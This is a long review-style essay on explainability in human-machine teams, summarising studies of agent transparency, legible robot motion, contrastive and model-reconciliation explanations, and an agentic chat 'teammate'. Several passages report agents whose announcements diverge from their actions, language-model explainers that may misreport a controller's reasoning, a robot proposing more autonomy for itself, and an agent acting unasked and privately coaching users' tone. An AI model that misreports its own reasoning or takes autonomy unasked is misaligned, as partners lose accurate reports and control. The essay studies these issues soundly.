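Few of these studies tested whether people understood the machine better. One that did used the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a group of soldiers and chooses its own actions, such as rerouting around an obstacle. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the mule on a display. The experimenters paused the simulation to ask what the mule was doing, why, and what would happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that participants answered the questions about reasons and about the future better when the display included projected outcomes than when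 it showed only the mule's status and reasons. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement, and no version of the display improved their understanding of what the mule was currently doing. Trust was highest when the display included projected outcomes, and workload did not change.

These results are closer to the firefighter's situation than those of the vehicle experiments, because the participants had to follow a moving machine while attending to something else. But they only watched the machine and did not have to fit their own work around its next move.

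The wider evidence mildly favours transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, eight of them based on the SAT model, and found a general trend towards better awareness and performance. Workload rose in only two studies. But twelve of the experiments used participants who were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The content of a message seemed to matter more than its length. In one study, a robot conveyed that it saw an obstacle and was turning. Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision did not improve awareness, presumably because people had already guessed the reason.

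Experienced operators did not always benefit either. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments with licensed crews in full nuclear power plant simulators. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that displaying the activity of individual automatic components shortened response times and lowered workload. But when an automatic system ran procedures across the whole plant, separate displays of its activity brought no clear benefit, and the crews noticed fewer deviations in the plant. Watching the automation may have distracted them from the process it was controlling. A firefighter who keeps checking a forearm screen could likewise miss a change in the smoke.

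### Intention shown through movement

Movement can convey an intention without a screen or a radio message. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two easily confused properties of motion. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can infer the goal quickly from the motion.

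Both measures assume that people expect robots to move efficiently. Let *C*(ξ) be the cost of a path ξ, such as its length. Then, up to a scaling factor:

predictability(ξ) = exp(−*C*(ξ))

The cheapest path to the goal is therefore the most predictable. Legibility depends on what the observer believes along the way:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ *P*(*G* | ξ₀→ₜ) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

*P*(*G* | ξ₀→ₜ) is the probability the observer assigns to the true goal *G* after seeing the path up to time *t*. The weight *f*(*t*) is larger at the start, so the robot scores more for revealing its goal early. A common choice is *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t*, the time remaining on a path of duration *T*.

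The observer estimates how likely each goal is by adding the effort the robot has spent so far to the least effort needed to finish, then comparing the total with the least effort needed from the start. The more effort the robot would have wasted if it were heading for a goal, the less likely that goal is. Suppose two doors are equally likely at first and equally far from the start. The effort so far cancels out, so if finishing at the left door would take 2 units less effort than finishing at the right, the probability of the left door is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

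Suppose the robot enters a hall with two doors side by side at the far end, and it is heading for the left one. On the direct path, it barely moves sideways at first, so the firefighter cannot tell which door it wants. On an exaggerated path, it swings out to the left immediately. The firefighter's probability for the left door at three moments might be as follows, with weights of 3, 2 and 1:

| Path | Early (weight 3) | Middle (weight 2) | Late (weight 1) | Legibility |
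|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | (1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9) ÷ 6 = 0.60 |
| Exaggerated | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | (2.1 + 1.8 + 0.95) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.81 |

The exaggerated path lets the firefighter start for the right-hand door sooner, but it takes the robot more time and battery power. A detour that turns a 10-metre run into 12 metres, for example, makes the robot travel 20% further. The exaggerated path is also less predictable. A detour that adds one unit of cost cuts the predictability score to e⁻¹, or about 37%, of the direct path's. A firefighter who already knew the robot was heading left might see it swing wide and wonder what it was avoiding.

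Exaggeration therefore helps only while the observer is unsure of the goal, and a single word over the radio might work as well without a detour. The calculation also assumes that the observer knows which goals are possible. If there were a third door further to the left, the same swing could suggest the wrong door.

### A policy that chooses again at every step

Legibility assumes that the robot has one goal for the whole path. Some learned policies, meaning trained rules for choosing actions, have no such fixed goal. Fernandes and Sardinha studied one in Overcooked-AI, a cooperative video game in which two players cook and serve onion soup. The policy's manager chooses among twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and its worker carries out the chosen subtask through individual moves. The manager chooses again at every time step, using only its current observation.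 It does not plan ahead or record why its choice changed.

Fernandes and Sardinha turned the manager's choices into messages beginning with phrases such as "I'll" or "Now I'll". In a pilot test, players could not keep up with a new message at every step, so the system sent at most one every six seconds, even if the subtask changed in that time. Written messages stayed on the screen for four seconds. The game ran at ten frames per second, so the manager could make about forty more choices while a message was still visible. One player noticed the agent announcing one thing and doing another, and began to watch its moves instead of its messages. Players who heard the messages spoken aloud felt less of a bond with the agent.

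A message such as "I am fetching the onion" is accurate in one important respect, because the manager has chosen that subtask and the choice is steering the worker. Fernandes and Sardinha call this the agent's current high-level intention, but they add that it is not a commitment to future behaviour. Under the definition at the start of this section, the message therefore describes a present choice rather than an intention, even though it is worded like a promise.

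Other researchers define intention without commitment. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) treats an agent's intention to fulfil a desire as the probability that it will do so from its current state. Researchers record the agent's behaviour to estimate how often it takes each action in each state and where that action leads. They then add up the probabilities of all the paths that end with the desired action in a suitable state. By this measure, a policy that chooses again at every step can have a strong intention to fetch an onion if it usually ends up fetching one.

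How strongly the manager's current subtask indicates what the machine will do next depends on how consistently the manager keeps the same subtask. Suppose fetching an onion takes 30 steps, or three seconds. If the manager keeps the same subtask with probability 0.99 at each step, it will finish without switching about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). If the probability is 0.95, it will do so only about 21% of the time. Montese's full calculation would also count cases where the policy switched away and came back.

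This number would help a partner more than the message alone, but it is a prediction. Montese acknowledges that the measure mixes what the agent is inclined to do with what its surroundings make easy. A robot in a corridor with one exit will almost certainly reach the exit, whatever it was trying to do. To separate the two, she is developing a second measure, the agent's highest possible chance of fulfilling a desire if it chose every action for that purpose.

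A defender of Montese's approach could say that commitment is just steadiness. If the policy kept going for the onion by another route when a player blocked its way, a partner would lose little by calling this an intention. That is a fair reply, and researchers can test it. The Overcooked policy does poorly on such a test, since Fernandes and Sardinha found that it often changed its choice even during stable stretches of play.

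A person who gives up a plan can warn whoever was relying on it. Even with a steady policy, the manager could not do this, because it has no record of what it announced and so cannot detect when an announcement stops being true. A separate program would have to compare each new choice with the last message and send a correction if they differ.

A partner told "I am fetching the onion" may therefore infer that the agent is heading for an onion now and will probably continue for the next moment. How much more the partner can infer depends on how often the agent has finished what it announced. The partner should not assume that the onion will reach the pot, or plan the next several seconds around it. The same limits would apply to a search robot with this kind of policy. If it reported "Going to room 5" and the firefighter relied on that and went to room 6, room 5 might stay unsearched.

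Fernandes and Sardinha propose making the manager keep a choice for longer than one time step, so that its announcements correspond to a plan. The partner could then rely on the announcements, but the robot would react more slowly. A robot committed to room 5 for the next minute would drive past a victim in the corridor unless its designers had specified which events should cancel the commitment. It would also have to tell the firefighter whenever the commitment was cancelled.

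## Understanding why the machine decided as it did

Suppose the robot abandons its planned route and drives to a closed door at the end of the corridor. An engineer might explain that the output of its sound-recognition network crossed a threshold. The firefighter would rather hear that there was a voice behind the door. Both explanations can be true, but the engineer's gives a cause of the robot's movement, whereas the firefighter wants a reason for it, meaning a fact that counts in favour of going to that door if the goal is to find victims.

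The firefighter can also check a reason, which they couldn't do with a threshold in a burning corridor. If the robot left its route because it heard a voice, and the voice came from the firefighter's own radio, they can send the robot back.

### Causes and reasons

People ask about someone's reasons for choosing a book, but about the causes of a fall. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses this difference to introduce the work of the psychologist Bertram Malle on how people explain behaviour. According to Malle, people first judge whether the behaviour was intentional. If it wasn't, they look only for causes. If it was, they choose among three kinds of explanation, shown here with the robot:

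- *Reasons* are the beliefs, desires and values in light of which someone acted. The robot went to the door because it believed a person was behind it and wanted to find victims.
- The *causal history of reasons* is the background that produced them. The robot's designers ranked voices above unsearched rooms.
- *Enabling factors* account for the success of an action. The robot got through the smoke because it has a thermal camera.

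Malle developed this scheme for human behaviour. Miller reports that Maartje de Graaf and Malle argue it should also apply to machines, because people who assign human-like traits to artificial agents will expect explanations in the same terms. People assign such traits readily. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities.

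More recently, *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) used 14 driving scenarios and found that participants rated explanations of the car's purpose much higher than explanations of what would have changed its behaviour. It made no difference whether a person or software was driving. Participants rated quality and trustworthiness, so the results show which explanations people prefer, not necessarily which ones help them work with the car.

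Citing an intention does not always help. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) gives the example of a drone that visits a location. Saying that it got there by flying, or that it intended to visit, tells the listener very little. It is more informative to say that the drone intended to go because someone had asked it to. A machine that explains itself therefore needs a way to decide which of its reasons the listener is missing.

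### "Why this corridor and not that one?"

What an explanation should contain depends largely on the question. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton, who wrote that every why-question has "an implicit *rather than* built into it". Miller calls the unspoken alternative the *foil*. His main findings about explanation include this contrast and also selection, meaning that people rarely want the complete cause of an event and pick one or two causes out of a great many.

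The foil, meaning the alternative the questioner has in mind, determines which cause to give. If the firefighter asks why the robot took the long corridor, meaning "rather than the short one", the answer is that rubble blocks the short one. If they mean "rather than waiting for me", the answer might be that the robot detected a voice upstairs. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that this was where the money was. That explains why he didn't rob other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything.

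Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, studied how listeners infer the foil of a why-question, the unstated alternative that the questioner has in mind. About 50 people read 15 short stories, each followed by a why-question, and chose the alternative they thought the questioner meant. Three other groups of similar size judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. People seem to look back from the outcome and ask what the questioner would have found less surprising.

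Language models were less reliable at this. GPT-5.2 matched people's most common choice in 10 of the 15 stories and Llama 3.1 70B in 12, while two much smaller models matched it in 6 and 5. Newer models may well do better. A firefighter can also avoid the problem by naming the foil and asking "Why not room 4?", which is about as short as "Why room 5?"

### Answers from a goal tree

Software agents built on the belief-desire-intention framework can answer such questions almost directly, because their programs already store goals and beliefs. Programmers arrange the goals in a tree. For some goals, the agent must complete every branch below them, and for others it must choose one. Conditions attached to the branches determine which are available.

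Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, illustrates this with an agent that wants coffee. It can get coffee from the kitchen (free but poor, and it needs a staff card), a colleague's office (if she is in) or a shop (good but expensive). The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. To explain why it fetched the card, an algorithm moves up the tree from that action and collects the goals above it, the conditions that made it possible or ruled out alternatives, and the preferences that decided among the remaining options. This gives six items, but only two remain if the user asks why the agent fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*.

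| Item in the full explanation | Kept in the contrastive one? |
|---|---|
| Goal: get coffee from the kitchen | No |
| Belief: I have my own card | Yes |
| Belief: a staff card is available | No |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | No |
| Preference: my own card over a colleague's | Yes |
| Preference: the kitchen over the shop | No |

The algorithm leaves out anything that would also have applied to fetching a colleague's card. It ignores the part of the tree above both actions, except for the point where their branches separate, because the agent made its choice there. If the user doesn't name a foil (the alternative to compare against), the algorithm builds an answer for every valid alternative and combines them. If the firefighter asks a search robot with such a tree "Why not room 4?", the robot could report the heat and omit the goal of finding victims, which applies equally to every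 room.

The preferences are the weak part of these answers. If the agent passed over an available option, the algorithm infers that it preferred the one it took, so "I preferred the kitchen" adds little to "I went to the kitchen". Designers can make the answers more informative by recording each option's benefits and drawbacks, so that the agent can report, for example, that the shop was too expensive.

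Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and found that contrastive explanations stayed about the same length once full ones grew beyond ten items. He then had people read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, giving each person full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, 3.0 to 3.2 with full ones, and 3.33 and 3.5 with none. Trust without explanations did not differ significantly from trust with either kind. In two scenarios, people who received the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than those who received none.

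A long explanation can therefore be worse than none, at least for trust in a machine that is behaving properly. A contrastive explanation can also fail by addressing the wrong alternative, or foil. Participants preferred the full explanation in two scenarios, and Winikoff suspects that the foil was poorly chosen in one of them. The contrastive explanation in that scenario covered why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but omitted that the pancake was ready to turn. The trust results deserve some caution because Winikoff was measuring trust and excluded 27 of 131 otherwise acceptable participants for answering questions about it inconsistently.

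### A teammate that states its goals

Winikoff's participants only read about machines, but in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) had 16 people work with a belief-desire-intention agent in a simulation called Blocks World for Teams. Two players search the rooms of a building for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. The players cannot see each other, and only one can be in a room at a time, so they waste effort unless they coordinate.

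Each person played once with an agent that explained itself and once with one that did not. Both agents reported what they saw and did, for example "I'm going to Room C1". The only difference was that the explaining agent also stated its goal, as in "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block".

The explanations did not make the teams faster. Teams took an average of 596 seconds to deliver six blocks with explanations and 593 without. Participants did feel better informed, rating "I had a good idea of what the agent was doing" at 6.1 out of 7 with explanations and 5.1 without, a significant difference. Ten of the 16 thought the agent without explanations told them too little, while only one thought this of the explaining agent. But their ratings of how well they understood the reasons for its behaviour were similar, at 5.9 with explanations and 5.7 without. A stated goal seems to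 have helped participants follow what the agent was doing more than why.

Harbers and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple, since participants could usually work out the agent's goal from its actions. Many participants also assumed from the start, correctly, that the agent would cooperate, so explanations had no mistaken expectation to correct. The researchers propose trying a less capable agent, such as a colour-blind one. They doubt that more participants would have changed the result, because the two averages were so close. This is too confident, because completion times varied so much that the reported figures imply a margin of error of at least a minute either way, enough to hide a useful gain.

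### Learned policies and language-model agents

Most machines that learn their behaviour have no goal tree to draw explanations from. One approach is to build a partial tree into them. The Overcooked agent studied by Fernandes and Sardinha can report that it moved left to fetch an onion, but not why it chose the onion over a dish, because nothing in the policy represents the alternatives.

Fernandes and Sardinha tested these messages with 38 people, most of them experienced gamers, who each played four 80-second rounds. Players who received no messages averaged 125 points, and those who received them as text or speech averaged 114. Players with messages improved by 9.3 points per round, compared with 4.6 for those without. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the sample was too small to detect a medium-sized effect.

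Researchers can also attribute goals to a policy from outside. Montese gives the example of asking why a self-driving car braked hard when another vehicle merged, instead of slowing gently or continuing. The method she is extending, described in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), answers such questions by reporting the desires that the agent is likely enough to fulfil. The paper criticises earlier methods for answering why-questions with a list of the agent's beliefs, which is how people usually explain *unintentional* behaviour. But researchers supply the list of candidate desires, so the method cannot report a goal they didn't think of.

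Agents built on language models can explain their decisions in words, but asking for an explanation can change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) had models choose between risky options, sometimes asking for a one-sentence or mathematical explanation. The request shifted the choices of conversational models, while four of seven reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, stayed largely stable. A firefighter who asks a machine built on a conversational model for its reason before it acts may therefore change what it decides.

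Some researchers use a language model to explain decisions made by a separate system. They give the model the beliefs and goals of a belief-desire-intention agent, or the rules and logs of another controller, and let it answer users' questions. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) finds this attractive because users can ask anything in ordinary language, but warns that nothing guarantees the answer matches the controller's reasoning. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues describe a system in which language-model agents handle the conversation while a separate planning program supplies the explanations, such as which goals conflict. This leaves the language model less to invent, although it can still misreport what it receives.

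### Explanation as model reconciliation

An agent can give a good reason that doesn't help because it assumes something the listener doesn't know. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) centre their theory on this gap. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, they argue that a plan needs explaining when it is the best plan given the robot's model, but not given what the human thinks is in that model.

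A model *M* here consists of the available actions (with their costs, preconditions and effects), the starting situation and the goal. Let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π in model *M*, and best(*M*) the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal. With *M*ᴿ as the robot's model and *M*ᴴ as the human's version of it, a plan calls for explanation when

*C*(π, *M*ᴿ) = best(*M*ᴿ), but *C*(π, *M*ᴴ) > best(*M*ᴴ)

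An explanation is a set of changes to *M*ᴴ, all of them consistent with *M*ᴿ, that produces an updated model *M′*. It is *complete* if the robot's plan is now the best one for the human too:

*C*(π, *M′*) = best(*M′*)

The *minimally complete* explanation is the smallest set of changes to the human's model that makes the plan optimal in that model. An algorithm finds it by starting from the human's model and searching through combinations of changes. The original definition also accepted explanations that only brought the plan closer to optimal, but *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book on the approach, requires the plan to become optimal.

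Suppose the robot has to reach a stairwell. The firefighter's floor plan shows two clear corridors leading there, one 10 metres long and the other 25. The robot takes the longer one because rubble has blocked the shorter one since the plan was drawn up. This looks like a mistake to the firefighter until the robot reports the rubble, which makes it clear that the 25-metre corridor is the shortest open route.

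The collapse has changed two other things. It has opened a gap in a wall into a storeroom, and it has blocked the storeroom's far door, which leads to the stairwell. If that door were clear, the route through the storeroom would be 15 metres. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish four types of explanation, which would give the firefighter different reports:

| Type | What it includes | What the robot reports |
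|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | Short corridor blocked, gap in the wall, storeroom door blocked |
| Plan patch | Differences that affect actions in the plan | Nothing, since both maps agree on the long corridor |
| Minimally complete | The fewest changes that make the plan best | Short corridor blocked |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest changes that keep it best whatever else the human learns | Short corridor blocked, storeroom door blocked |

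The shortest sufficient report stops being sufficient if the firefighter later notices the gap in the wall, because they will then see a 15-metre route and conclude again that the robot chose badly. The monotonic explanation prevents this by mentioning the storeroom door in advance. That seems worthwhile for a long search, but it uses radio time on a door the firefighter may never think about.

A person's model can also be wrong about the robot itself. Fetch, a real robot, has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will see the tucking as wasted effort. Their model of Fetch differs from the correct one in three ways, but learning only that driving requires a tucked arm is enough for them to make sense of Fetch's plan.

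The theory assumes that the robot has an accurate copy of the human's model and that the human can plan as well as the robot. The first assumption is reasonable for a printed floor plan but much less so for what a tired firefighter remembers of it. In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017), Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues expect robots to infer much of the human's model from observation, because constant questions would add to people's workload. There may also be more than one smallest explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory.

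A robot doesn't need a copy of the human's model if the human asks a contrastive question. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats "Why not the short corridor?" as a constraint on the planning problem. The planner tries to find a plan that uses the short corridor, and its failure to find one is the explanation. But the firefighter has to notice something odd and find time to ask.

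### Doing what the partner expects

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation through *explicable planning*. It looks for a plan that reaches the goal in its own model and whose cost in the human's model is close to best(*M*ᴴ), so that the human sees roughly what they expected. This differs from legible motion, which helps an observer work out an unknown goal. In the example, the robot would have to drive down the short corridor and push the rubble aside. If it can't, no explicable plan exists.

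In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) measured the trade-off between plan cost and explanation length in simulated search-and-rescue problems. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 units but needed an explanation of 2.5 changes to the human's model. Explicable plans needed no explanation, but their cost was nearly three times as high, at 16 units. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 units and needed one change.

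The best choice depends on how much effort communication takes. If communicating one change counts as *k* units of robot effort, the totals are 5.5 + 2.5*k*, 8.5 + *k* and 16. The robot should take its best plan and explain it when *k* is below 2, compromise when *k* is between 2 and 7.5, and do what the human expects when *k* is above 7.5. These thresholds are only illustrative, because the averages come from different sets of problems. In a fire, if the radio works, reporting that rubble blocks the route takes far less effort than moving it. If the radio is down, the case for the expected route is stronger, provided it is passable.

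Chakraborti and colleagues also tested the theory on people. First, 22 participants played the robot and explained 12 routes to a teammate by marking changes on the teammate's outdated map. The 12 participants who were free to mark whatever they thought relevant mostly marked every difference. The 10 who had to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations. So people can explain plans this way, but they usually don't do it unprompted when there is no penalty for saying more. Many also added written comments, and participants were more convinced that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient.

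In the second study, 27 participants played the outside commander. For each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable, earning 50 points for a correct judgement and losing 20 for a wrong one. They also lost 5 points for each explanation they requested. When participants asked for one, they overwhelmingly judged correctly. They asked less often about explicable plans, as the theory predicts, but still did so about a third of the time, which suggests that people can't always tell that a plan is the best one even when their map is right.

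The result is encouraging, though limited. Once the explanation had corrected their map, participants only had to compare routes on it. They were under no time pressure, and the study didn't compare the explanation with any other kind, such as a plain statement of the robot's goal. Participants also didn't have to act on the answer, as a firefighter following the robot would.

### Whether a machine can have reasons

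If we say the robot went to the door because it *believed* someone was there and *wanted* to find victims, we describe it as having a mind. One can object that the robot has only sensor readings and numbers, and that its behavior has causes but not reasons. In Malle's account, giving someone's reasons implies that they have a point of view and act rationally on it. A partner who accepts this way of talking about a robot may come to expect the rest of what goes with a mind, such as understanding what is at stake or keeping its word.

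The usual reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called treating something as having beliefs and goals the *intentional stance*. People are entitled to take this stance wherever it lets them predict behaviour, without settling what is going on inside. Miller similarly points out that people use everyday talk of beliefs and desires to predict each other, even though it may not describe what causes human behaviour. Nettle (2023), in *How can I explain this to you?*, adds that a neural explanation and an intentional explanation of the same decision do not compete, because each describes the behaviour from a different perspective.

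This reply makes the question testable. Heider observed that people who fail to reach a goal one way will try another. Miller repeats an example from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in which Romeo will climb or knock down a wall that separates him from Juliet, while iron filings drawn to a magnet stop at the wall. A robot that finds its short corridor blocked and takes the long one behaves like Romeo. Anyone who credited it with the goal of reaching the stairwell could have predicted the detour without knowing anything about its network. The case for crediting a machine with goals and beliefs is even stronger for a belief-desire-intention agent, because its "belief" that the corridor is blocked is a stored entry that its program reads when it chooses a route. The case is much weaker for the Overcooked policy, whose subtasks change constantly, even though "I'll get the onion" sounds natural.

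Even when explanations help people predict what an agent will do, they may still raise false expectations. Players who heard the Overcooked agent's messages spoken aloud rated their bond with it at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for players who read the same messages and 4.7 for those who got none. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that speech made the agent seem like a partner who would keep its word, and that it then failed to do so. Only ten people heard the spoken messages, and a poor synthetic voice could also have put them off. If Fernandes and Sardinha are right, designers could word messages more carefully. For example, an agent could tell the firefighter "Voice detected behind the door, going to check" instead of "I heard someone and I want to help", which gives the same reason but raises higher expectations.

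## Understanding the machine's purpose and role in the team

For one of the Sonalysts respondents, explainability meant knowing the machine's role. This may be harder to explain than it sounds, because a machine's actual role may differ from the one its designers intended and from what it is doing at the moment.

### Purpose, role and goal

Suppose a manufacturer built the tracked robot to map buildings for surveyors, but a fire service bought it and assigned it to find victims. The robot is now driving back to the truck to recharge. Mapping is its *purpose*, the use its designers intended. Finding victims is its *role*, the part of the team's work that others rely on it to do. Recharging is its current *goal*.

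A firefighter who knows only the robot's role may see it drive past three unsearched rooms and assume it has already searched them. Knowing its goal prevents that mistake. Knowing its original purpose can explain odder behaviour. For example, a robot converted from mapping might record every wall but miss a crawling child, because mapping software often discards moving objects to keep them from blurring the map.

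Purpose also affects trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a review from 2004, start from the problem that people often cannot fully understand a complex machine, so trust guides how far they rely on it. They distinguish three bases for that trust:

- *Performance* is what the machine does and how reliably. The robot found nine of ten dummies in training.
- *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. It uses a thermal camera, which works in smoke.
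- *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended.

When the robot faces a new kind of situation, the firefighter has no record of performance to go on. They might still rely on a robot designed for burning buildings, because its designers presumably planned for such situations. That reasoning doesn't apply to a converted mapping robot, so a firefighter who doesn't know about the conversion would trust it for a bad reason.

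### What a robot should convey

In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons (2013) argued that researchers had defined transparency too narrowly, mostly as explaining odd behaviour or reporting reliability. He proposed six "models", or bodies of information, that a robot and its wider system should convey. The right-hand column applies them to the fire.

| Model | What it covers | What the firefighter would know |
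|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Why the robot exists and its broad rules for dealing with people | It was built for mapping and may refuse an order to enter a very hot room |
| Task | Current task and goal, progress, abilities and errors | It is recharging, with four of nine rooms searched |
| Analytical | The principles behind its decisions | It ranks rooms by heat and sound |
| Environment | Terrain, weather, dangers and time limits | The stairs will soon be too hot to use |
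| Teamwork | Who does what, and how much autonomy the robot has | It searches and chooses its route, and the firefighter opens doors |
| Human state | The partner's workload, emotions and physical condition | It has detected that the firefighter is tiring |

The label "intentional" is confusing because Lyons uses it for the robot's purpose and general conduct, while the robot's current intentions belong to his task model. He illustrates the difference with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. Hovering makes sense if the robot's current task is to check a victim for signs of life, but if it should be flying back to base, something is probably wrong. Knowing that the robot exists to rescue people would not help an observer tell which is the case.

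The intentional model includes whether the robot can override a person's order, and when. A firefighter should not discover this during a fire.

Lyons proposed a framework but did not test it. It mainly adds the human side of the team to the levels of agent transparency described earlier. Two of his models can interact. For example, he suggests that a robot might recommend more autonomy for itself when it detects that its partner is overloaded. If the partner accepts, the division of labour changes, and both need to know who now does what.

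### Two partners and an unsearched room

Suppose the commander's briefing assigns the robot every room that is too hot for a person, and the firefighter every room with a jammed door. Room 6 is hot and its door is jammed. The robot tries the door, records the room as the firefighter's and drives on to room 7. The firefighter sees the robot pause at room 6, feels heat from the door and assumes that the robot has scanned inside, so nobody searches the room.

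Both partners followed the briefing, and each knew what it was doing itself. The mistake concerned the other's work. Whether the robot's next report reveals it depends on what the report covers:

| The robot reports | What the firefighter can conclude |
|---|---|
| "Searching room 7." | The robot has finished with room 6, perhaps after searching it |
| "Room 6 door jammed." | The robot did not get in, so the room may be the firefighter's |
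| "Room 6 is yours." | The firefighter is responsible for the room |
| "You are searching room 6." | The robot is wrong about the firefighter and needs correcting |

The third report is an example of *teamwork transparency*, which discloses how the team has divided its work. The fourth is an example of the two-way form, in which the machine also models its human partner and displays that model. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* argues that people should be able to correct the model as well as see it. The robotic mule described earlier displayed what it perceived its squad was doing, but all four versions of the display in that experiment included this information, so the results cannot show whether it helped.

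A simpler safeguard would be to keep every room on an open list until one partner explicitly claims it. The robot would then not have to guess what the firefighter is doing. Even if its guesses were right 95% of the time, it would be wrong about one room, on average, in a building with 20. Displaying the guesses lets the firefighter catch that error only if they are looking at the display, whereas an unclaimed room can trigger an alarm.

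### Seeing what the machine believes about you

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested whether people benefit from seeing a machine's beliefs about their goal. In the study's computer game, a human "worker" walks to one of four stations. A software "fetcher" has to infer which station from the worker's movements and bring the matching tool.

The fetcher starts with a probability for each station. When the worker moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales all of them to add up to 1. It commits to a station once that station's probability exceeds 0.95. If two equally likely stations remain and the worker takes one step away from the first, the second's probability rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.025), or about 0.952, just above the threshold.

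The analysis covered 279 players in three groups. One group never saw the fetcher's beliefs about which stations were still possible, another always saw them, and the third could see them by pressing a button. Each player tried four scenarios three times. The groups needed almost the same number of steps (p = 0.965), and neither completion time nor satisfaction differed significantly. The display did not add to players' mental workload.

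Players' comments were more favourable. Of those who always saw the fetcher's beliefs, 49% described deliberately trying to influence it, for example by coaxing it towards a toolbox. Of those who never saw them, 36% expressed confusion about its behaviour. ChatGPT sorted these comments into themes and the first author checked the results, so the percentages are weaker evidence than the step counts.

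The display may have had little to add in this game, because the fetcher drew its beliefs entirely from the player's own moves and about 65% of players noticed that it was following their direction. In the room 6 case, the firefighter has no such clue, because the robot's false belief produces the same behaviour as a completed search. A better test of two-way transparency would give the machine a wrong belief that its partner cannot detect by watching it move.

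### Displaying good intentions

A human partner may also want to know whether the machine is meant to act in their interest. Lyons and colleagues expect information suggesting that a teammate is benevolent to increase trust, as it does between people. The National Academies committee cites an experiment by Panganiban, Matthews and Long (2020) in which displaying an autonomous system's benevolent intent improved trust and team collaboration. The committee doesn't report the size of the effect or the design of the experiment, so its summary is weak evidence for having robots display friendly messages.

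"I will stop searching and lead you out if your air runs low" is more useful to a firefighter than "I am here to support you", because it gives a specific priority that the firefighter can test in training. A designer can make any robot say "I am here to support you", even one that will abandon its partner when its battery runs low.

### An agent in the team chat

People who work with a machine every day can still be unsure what it is for. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* reports on Team Agent, which a large technology company placed in the group chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams over five months in 2026. Team Agent could file software bugs, schedule meetings and summarise discussions, often without being asked. It also coached people on their communication. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams.

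The users disagreed about what kind of thing the machine was. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, while other users compared it to a talkative intern or a failing apprentice. One user asked, in effect, what it was and what it was doing. Its position in the team was also unclear, and one user compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people.

The agent also misunderstood people's roles. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, as if the vice-president were responsible for fixing them. One user said that when the agent reacted to requests for help in a group chat, colleagues assumed somebody was handling the problem and stopped replying, which the user called a "bystander effect". This resembles the failure at room 6, except that here only the people were mistaken about who was doing the work.

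Some users moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, out of the shared channels and into private chats without the agent. One said the agent felt like "big brother" and suspected that their team was using the team chat less. Another felt pressure to sound positive after the agent privately messaged people about their tone.

The evidence for withdrawal is what a few people told interviewers, and the researchers deliberately chose users with both good and bad opinions of the agent. The study can therefore show that these reactions occur but not how common they are. The researchers worked for the same company as the developers, though the developers did not see the raw interviews.

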